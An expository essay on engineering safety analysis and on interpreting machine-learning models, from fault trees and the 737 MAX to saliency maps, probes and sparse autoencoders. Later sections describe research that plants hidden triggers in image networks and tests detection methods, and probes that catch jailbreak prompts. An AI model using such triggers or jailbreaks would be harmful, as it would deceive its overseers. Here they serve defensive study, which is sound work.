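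The usual example is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most probably, the spacecraft's legs shook as they unfolded, and their sensors registered the shaking as a touchdown. The software then switched off the descent engines, as it was supposed to do after landing, about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both worked as specified. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs would produce such signals, but nobody had put this in the software requirements.

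System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Thomas (2020) describes it in four steps, which apply to the emergency brake as follows.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the losses are injuries, and the hazards include a car moving towards a pedestrian and a car stopping suddenly in front of traffic.
2. Draw the control structure. The brake computer commands the brakes and receives feedback from the camera, radar and wheels. The driver also commands the brakes, and receives feedback from the road and the dashboard.
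3. Identify unsafe control actions. The computer might not brake when it should, brake when it should not, brake too late, or release the brakes too early.
4. Find scenarios in which each unsafe action would occur, including ones where every part works.

Early release can happen when a small child drops below the camera's field of view as the car gets close. The software removes the child from its list of objects, finds nothing ahead and releases the brakes. No part has failed, so an FMEA of the camera would probably have no row for this case.

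The fourth step relies on the process model, which is the controller's stored estimate of the state of whatever it controls. Thomas (2024) uses this concept to diagram the lander accident. Disabling the thrusters is unsafe in the air, but the controller commands it because a false touchdown signal makes the process model wrongly indicate that the spacecraft has landed. An engineer can trace this chain on paper before anyone builds the spacecraft.

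Slides published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) distinguish unreliability from danger. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers failures that make a system unreliable but not unsafe. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is needed for scenarios that are unsafe even though nothing is unreliable. Fault trees and STPA both apply to failures that also cause harm.

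Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they are the method's main advocates, and they refer readers to presentations at their own university's workshops. A longer list of scenarios doesn't show how many accidents the method prevents. STPA produces no probabilities, so an engineer with 300 scenarios still has to judge which to deal with first.

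### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these methods depend on the judgement of the people who fill in the tables. Analysts of the Boeing 737 MAX had the complete design and still misjudged it.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too high an angle. The airplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. It could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. False sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

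One line of an FMEA is enough to connect the sensor to the accident. If the sensor reads too high, MCAS pushes the nose down. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate without cause. It rated the consequence in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic in the FAA's scheme, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly.

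The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in 2019 and found that Boeing had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. A false reading also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the real crews faced several alarms at once. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a reaction time of about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

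Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Lion Air airplane had the same problem on the flight before the crash. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit suggested switching off the motor that moves the tail surface, and the crew landed safely. The next day's crew did not switch it off, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the airplane crashed.

Telling the pilots about MCAS would not necessarily have prevented both accidents. Boeing told airlines about the system after the first crash. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, as the procedure directed, but the airplane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel that moves the tail surface. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

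In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that the unmodified fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. They assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail to cope with a false activation. The FAA let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came three months later.

With access to the design, engineers could see how one bad sensor could bring down the airplane, but they could not tell from the design how a startled crew would react. The severity rating depended on that reaction. By rating the failure "major", Boeing in effect assumed that the chance of a crew failing to cope was negligible.

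### The Toyota inquiries

The main question in the inquiries into Toyota's throttle software was whether it had a fault. In 2009 and 2010, many American drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of cars for floor mats that could trap the accelerator and for pedals that could stick. NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could also be responsible.

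NASA's engineers studied the throttle control of the 2005 Camry, including more than 280,000 lines of code. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings in the reported high-speed incidents. They did find that tiny metal growths called tin whiskers could short-circuit some pedal sensors. They also wrote that their failure to find proof did not clear the system, because no one could prove that something so complex was incapable of causing the incidents. NHTSA concluded that the known causes were trapped and sticking pedals, and that many other drivers had probably pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

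Michael Barr, an embedded software consultant, later led a longer review of Toyota's code for plaintiffs suing the company. He testified in an Oklahoma trial in October 2013 about a Camry that had crashed in 2007, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. According to Barr, a change to a single bit of memory could stop one of the program's main tasks while the throttle was open. That task both calculated the throttle position and ran several of the checks that should have caught a stuck throttle. He was describing a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a function and its protection.

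Barr also disputed facts that NASA had relied on. Toyota had told NASA that the computer's main memory could detect and correct errors, but Barr said that in this model it could not. Toyota had put the peak use of one critical region of memory at 41%, but he calculated 94%, close enough to full that the region might overflow and corrupt neighbouring data.

Toyota argued that nobody had reproduced the failure in a real car without deliberately corrupting its memory, and that the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Barr had no direct trace of a changed bit in the crashed car, but he argued that the software was more likely than not the cause. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

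NASA looked for a flaw that could explain the reported incidents and found none it could demonstrate. Barr looked for defects that could have caused a particular crash, and a civil jury needed only to think it more likely than not that they had. Barr's work weakens NASA's finding, because part of NASA's analysis relied on what Toyota had said about the hardware. But reading the code showed Barr only how a failure could happen, and not how often it would. If the bit that triggers the failure changes only once in the lifetimes of a million cars, the failure is possible but explains almost none of the complaints.

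### Proof as the strongest use of a readable design

A reviewer can miss a fault in 280,000 lines of code. Formal verification replaces the reviewer's reading with a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. Take a brake program that should act when the time to collision is under one second. Its specification might be:

for every distance d and closing speed v, if d < v × 1 second, the program requests braking

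A test checks one pair of values, while a proof covers each branch of the program and uses algebra to show that no pair breaks the rule. A small program called a proof checker then confirms every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This avoids the limits of testing described earlier because the conclusion does not depend on how many cases anyone has tried.

The obstacle used to be labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and about three for CompCert, which translates programs into machine code. Language models have changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a firm called Theorem in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.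 Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a property of the compiled program, then proved that property in the proof checker Rocq. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries and show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks and about a billion lines of Rocq, too many for anyone to review by eye, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

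These proofs cover only a model of the computer, in this case a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified account of the Linux operating system. Faults can remain outside that model. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of a fuzzing campaign against a program verified in Lean, another proof system. In 105 million runs, the campaign found no memory errors in the application code. It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run.

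A proof can also establish the wrong property. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of formally specified programming problems used to test AI systems. They found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. A program could satisfy one of these specifications and still do the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, but the audit supports their argument.

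A specification also omits any hazards that its writers missed. The lander's software could have been proved to meet its requirements, because the requirements did not cover the shaking legs. MCAS pushed the nose down when its sensor reported a high angle, as Boeing had specified. A valid proof of that behaviour would not have made the airplane safer.

### Where a learned component stops the analysis

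If the camera channel recognises pedestrians with a neural network, engineers can still apply all these methods to the rest of the car, but not to the network itself.

An FMEA needs parts with recognisable ways of failing. An engineer can treat the whole network as one part and list what its output might do: miss a pedestrian, report one who is not there, put one in the wrong place, or respond late. This is useful and requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But the next level down consists of weights, and a weight being too low is not a failure mode whose effect anyone can trace.

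In the fault tree, "software fails to recognise the pedestrian" becomes an event with nothing beneath it. In ordinary code, an engineer could look for causes, such as an overflow or a missing case, and remove them, but for the network the engineer can only enter a failure probability estimated from testing. The tree also cannot show whether the camera's network shares a weakness with the radar's. If one team trained both on data from dry, sunny roads, the beta factor might be large, and inspecting the weights of either network would not reveal it.

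STPA gets further because it has engineers plan for wrong feedback. An engineer can ask what the car should do if the network loses a pedestrian at close range, and require the brakes to stay on for another second. That protects against the error whatever its cause. But in the fourth step, engineers must also work out why the feedback would be wrong. They can list only the conditions they think of, which would probably not have included the reflective strips in the IIHS tests.

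A proof requires a specification, and nobody can write one for "this image contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Specifications are easier to write when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state what the network should advise when the other aircraft was far away. For image networks, researchers can prove that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture will not change the answer, but this does not prove that the answer is right.

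### Putting an error rate into the tree

Some engineers accept that they cannot analyse the inside of a network and instead treat its error rate like the failure rate of a part. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they are about to enter a prohibited area.

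Standard aviation practice leaves software errors out of fault trees because they are systematic. Pai includes the network's errors. He argues that although the network always gives the same answer to the same image, images arrive in an unpredictable mix, so wrong answers occur with some long-run frequency that the tree can use.

He then works downwards from a safety target. A faulty alert counts as a minor failure, since the pilots are also watching for signs, and the limit is one per thousand flight hours. The network's share of that comes to two missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations. The system looks at 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of missing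 the sign is:

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of two in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai adds a margin by requiring the network to miss no more than one image in ten. At that rate, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000, or about a quarter of the limit. A network that is wrong on 10% of images therefore appears to meet an aviation target, even though that error rate sounds far too high for a safety system.

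The result depends on the frames being independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive video frames are not. If glare hides a sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose glare hides the sign in all 12 frames on 1% of approaches. The network can still meet the limit of one miss in ten images, but the system now misses at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the target. Glare affects all 12 images, just as the shared cause affects both channels of the emergency brake.

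Pai answers that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that testers must check the finished system on realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable, but it makes the per-image limit a design goal, so the evidence of safety has to come mostly from testing whole approaches to signs. For 95% confidence, the system must complete about 15,000 approaches without a miss. That much testing is feasible for a minor failure, but the equivalent testing for a catastrophic one is not. Pai also leaves false alarms and confusing signs for later work, and says that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

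A fixed error rate also doesn't reflect changing conditions. The network may miss one image in ten on average but nearly every image in fog, while the number in the tree stays the same. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) try to update the analysis while the system runs. They replace the fault tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading into it. When new evidence arrives, a computer recalculates the other probabilities.

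Their example is a simulated line of self-driving vehicles following a leader, with a neural network that reads speed-limit signs. A method called SafeML compares each camera image with the training images for the sign the network reported, and flags the image if it looks too different. The flag goes into the Bayesian network along with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensors.

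Without SafeML, the system could treat a misread sign as correct. When the vehicle's speed was within the limit the network had reported, the system gave a 42% probability to "fully safe" and 4% to "critical failure" of the learned component, even if the reported limit was wrong. When SafeML flagged an image, the probability of "fully safe" fell to 2% and "critical failure" rose to 54%, although speed and distance still looked normal. The vehicle then switched to a simpler form of cruise control.

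The size of that change depends on the probabilities built into the diagram, so it shows that the flag has a strong effect, not that the flag is usually right. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list ten cases with SafeML in use. SafeML flagged eight, including two in which the network had read the sign correctly. They also report that SafeML occasionally missed an error. They concentrated on images the network had misread, so the ten cases cannot show how often the flag would be right on an ordinary road. An engineer would need that figure to put SafeML itself into a fault tree.

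## Models simple enough to read, and explanations added afterwards

Engineers who want to understand a learned component can train a model simple enough to read, or keep an opaque one and add a separate method that explains its outputs. The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate model made of readable rules included the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the episode and reanalysed the data with a newer method.

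The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the intensive care that was keeping these patients alive.

Researchers normally check a model on held-out patients, whose records they leave out of the training data. That check could not have revealed this fault, because the held-out patients had received the same care. The asthmatics among them had also done well, so their low risk scores were correct. A model without the rule would probably have done slightly worse on this check. The failures would have started only when doctors acted on the scores. Caruana (2017) later made the point with an imaginary model that was trained on a million patients and does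 very well on test data. He considers it unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

The project's researchers knew several ways to repair the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. They chose logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, so that they could change the weight for asthma.

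### Reading a model term by term

The newer method is an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model has 46 single features and 10 pairs, so a doctor can look at all 56 graphs.

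The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else about a patient contributes zero, the total is −0.85, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. A reader can see how much age and fever each add to the total.

Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC. For pneumonia, AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

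| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single features only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model was also as accurate as the best of the 1990s neural networks, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk.

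The asthma pattern reappeared, and an expert could remove it by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The strange shape of the heart-rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had recorded every normal rate as zero.

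Reading a model has limits. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous, but they would probably have missed a misleading pattern that matched their expectations. The graphs show correlations and can change if someone adds or removes a feature and retrains the model. The model that predicts returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, too many to read in full, so Caruana and colleagues looked only at the terms that mattered most for particular patients.

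### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with readable models instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original everywhere, it could replace the original, so it has to be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

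Even an explanation that gives the same outputs as the original model may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the fitted model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS did not use it.

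COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The simpler model's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can see immediately that the simpler model ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores it too.

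Rudin also explains why accurate readable models should be common. Many models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. Finding it can take a lot of computation and expertise. She therefore suggests that governments ban opaque models for some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version of this proposal would make companies report how well readable models perform on the same task.

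### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. Her claim is strongest for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure).

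Recent results on such tables mostly support her. *XNNTab* (2025) compares readable and opaque models on seven datasets by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best readable model was within 0.02 of the best opaque one on six datasets and 0.064 behind on the seventh. The choice of readable model mattered much more, since logistic regression was over 0.4 behind on three datasets.

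However, the opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote. She used boosted trees as her benchmark, but researchers now also have tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many tables. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these are typically 2 to 4 percentage points ahead of boosted trees. Credit scoring was one of Rudin's main examples, because a readable model had matched the opaque ones in a 2018 contest. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a tabular foundation model beat the strongest boosted-tree method on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

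Readable versions of the new models may close much of this gap. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts from a weighted average of the outcomes of earlier cases, so a user can see which cases influenced the prediction. Across 55 datasets, it came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque model. But a neural network still determines which cases are similar, and the user cannot read that step.

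All these comparisons use held-out data, on which the asthma rule would have improved a model's score. A two-point lead may therefore come partly from patterns that an expert would have removed, and nobody can tell how much without reading the model.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and language. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the usual view that simple models lose accuracy on complex data with many inputs. A reader would also learn nothing from a short rule about the brightness of one pixel. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in its training data. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. The comparison determines the answer, but the network's earlier layers determine what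 counts as a resemblance, and those layers are as hard to read as those of an ordinary network. For language, nobody has built a readable model that writes as well as a large language model.

### What a saliency map shows

People who need an opaque image network can try to explain its outputs afterwards. Feature attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a picture in which the influential pixels are bright. The simplest version is the gradient:

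E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the network's score for one answer, such as "pedestrian". The map shows how sensitive S is to a small change in each pixel. Other methods average the maps of several noisy copies of the image, or cover one patch at a time and record how far S drops.

An engineer hopes to learn from the attribution map how the network will treat other images. If the bright pixels lie on the zebra crossing instead of the person, the network may miss people who cross elsewhere. In a 2016 demonstration, researchers used an attribution method to show that a network was recognising wolves by the snow behind them.

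Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps that explain why a photograph of a husky might be labelled "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute" look almost the same.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

A saliency map that explains a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed the same even when no trained weights were left.

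Researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had recognised it. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a network. People can easily mistake such an outline for an explanation because they expect a network to base its output on the objects.

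Later researchers found weaknesses in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that uninformative maps can score well, so the test cannot rank methods. Researchers still use it as a minimum check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image network designed to be readable patch by patch.

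### Searching for planted faults

A map can depend on the network and still fail to reveal a fault. Researchers test for this by planting a known fault in a network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to judge age from X-rays of hands, with a hospital tag on every training image of a child before puberty. They called a network faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time. They repeated the experiment with stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag, and with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

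Each map received a score for how closely it matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. On tagged hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty networks, but they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks that ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have mistaken a sound network for a faulty one.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where a map has no tag to highlight. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that explanations can confirm a fault if it is visible and the user already suspects it. In a trial with 200 people, those not warned of a possible fault did not reliably reject the faulty networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this.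 It proposes a different way to compare explanations and argues that some may help detect unknown faults.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A smiley sticker made the network label a photograph "bullfrog", a fork anywhere in the picture could make it choose "cicada", and a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans, triggered some of the other faults. The faults lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by only 2.9 percentage points.

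They first gave 16 attribution methods the easy task of locating the sticker in images that already contained it. Only one, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently did better than an edge detector.

They then tried feature synthesis, which needs no example of the fault. A program searches for image features that push the network towards a chosen wrong answer, and a person looks at the results and guesses the trigger. They tested nine such methods on 1,000 people, who chose from eight possible triggers. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people were right no more than half the time with any method. None of the methods worked when the trigger was a visual style.

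Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry in a follow-up contest beat the earlier record of 49%. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The visual styles remained hard to find. Unlike an engineer checking a real brake, the contestants knew that the faults existed and which wrong answers they produced. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so natural ones may be harder to find. Many researchers have since turned from maps of the input to the features and circuits inside large networks.

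### From one output to the next

People can use a readable model to predict how it will handle new cases because the part they read is also the part that computes the answer. The asthma graph applies to every asthmatic patient, including those who have not yet fallen ill. But predicting a failure also required knowing, from outside the model, that these patients are in danger without intensive care.

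A gradient map is exact only for one image and very small changes to it. If a model's score were 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient would be 3 and −2 for every input, and one map would describe the whole model. A neural network's gradient differs from image to image, so a map computed for a pedestrian in daylight describes how the network reached its output for that image but may not apply to the same pedestrian at night.

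An engineer can still use the map to choose an experiment. If it highlights the zebra crossing, the engineer can edit the crossing out of 500 pictures and count how many pedestrians the network now misses. If misses rise from 1% to 40%, the engineer has good grounds to expect failures away from crossings. That evidence comes from the experiment, though, and would be just as strong if the engineer had tried it on a hunch.

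Casper and colleagues automated this process in 2023. Their program looked for ordinary pictures that change a network's answer when pasted into another image, then tested each one on 50 images. It found, for example, that adding a cat could make a network call a photocopier a printer. With pedestrian detection in mind, they also looked for pictures that would make a network mistake clothing for traffic objects such as street signs. Only one of 1,000 candidates worked on at least half the images. Either the network rarely makes this mistake or the program is bad at finding it, so the result is weak evidence that the network is safe.

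## Looking inside large neural networks

A saliency map shows which parts of an input influenced a network's output. Researchers who study large language models mostly look at the steps between input and output. As a model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to compute the output. The activations change with every word, though the model's weights stay the same across inputs. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and produces 3,584 activations at each layer for every word or piece of a word.

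Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers represent and how the network computes with them. If it succeeds, engineers might find the cause of a failure in the activations before the failure appears in the output.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher labels a few thousand prompts as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and records the activations h at one layer. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b for the formula

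probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The output is one number per prompt. A probe costs very little to run, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

Probes can be very accurate. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a probe to detect harmful prompts, using 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, an open Google model. They tested it on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) and some that looked harmful but weren't. The probe's AUC was above 0.99, meaning that it almost always scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one.

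But training a probe requires examples labelled for a particular property, so nobody can train one for an unforeseen fault. A probe also learns whatever happens to separate the two sets of examples. In an early version of the DeepMind data, the harmless prompts included questions but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Even a sound probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and later layers may not use it.

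### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers want to list what a model represents without guessing in advance. Examining one neuron at a time mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes in the activations h, without labels, and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

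f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and ĥ approximates the original activations using those features. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. A researcher or another language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

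*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives examples of features, such as one for musical genres that express discontent. Researchers at Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's mid-sized models. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers' list covers at most about 3% of them, and an engineer who finds no feature for a certain fault has learned very little about whether the model has that fault.

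A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

The DeepMind researchers found that classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder features did almost perfectly on familiar data but generalized less well to new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe. They had expected the sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns such as question marks. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Some of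 the information was missing from the reconstruction itself, since a full probe also did worse on ĥ than on h.

After this and several similar results elsewhere, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still found them useful for debugging data, because a feature that responded to question marks had exposed the flaw in the training set. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws about as well with simpler methods.

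Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed how much the harmful-prompt experiment could show. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that separated every concept perfectly might not give a better classifier, because there was never a strong reason to expect classifiers to generalise better when they use fewer concepts. The DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful requests is a task people care about, and that a tool that does worse than a simple probe at it has a practical problem, whatever the reason. Both points seem right. The features may still be meaningful, but an engineer who wants to detect a known kind of failure should train a probe first.

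### Attribution graphs

A list of features describes the state of a model at one point in its computation. An attribution graph shows how some features lead to others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in five steps:

1. They train a replacement for part of the model. It reads the activations at each layer and imitates the blocks that process each word, but it does so with features that people can name.
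2. They run one prompt through it and add correction terms, so that every number matches the original model on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.
3. They calculate the effect of each active feature on each later one, which is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight connecting the two. The effects that arrive at a feature add up to its total input.
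4. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
5. They change some features in the original model and check whether the answer shifts as the graph implies.

For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Amodei describes a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Researchers can use such a graph to predict that, if the path is real, replacing the Texas feature with one for California will change the answer to Sacramento.

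The fourth step typically removes nine-tenths of the features and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections for one word of output. Without the correction terms, the replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next word as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The corrections make the replacement's values match the original's, but they appear in the graph as unexplained inputs.

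Because attention is frozen, the graphs show what information moved from one word to another but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to include an account of attention.

The replacement may also reach the right answer through different steps from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this type of replacement on a small logical model whose workings are known. The penalty that keeps features sparse encouraged the replacement to turn a chain of several steps into a sum of separate one-step shortcuts, and it did. Suppose a real model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but the graph shows "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin". The graph gives the right answer for this prompt, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what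 else will go wrong if the model has a false belief about Texas.

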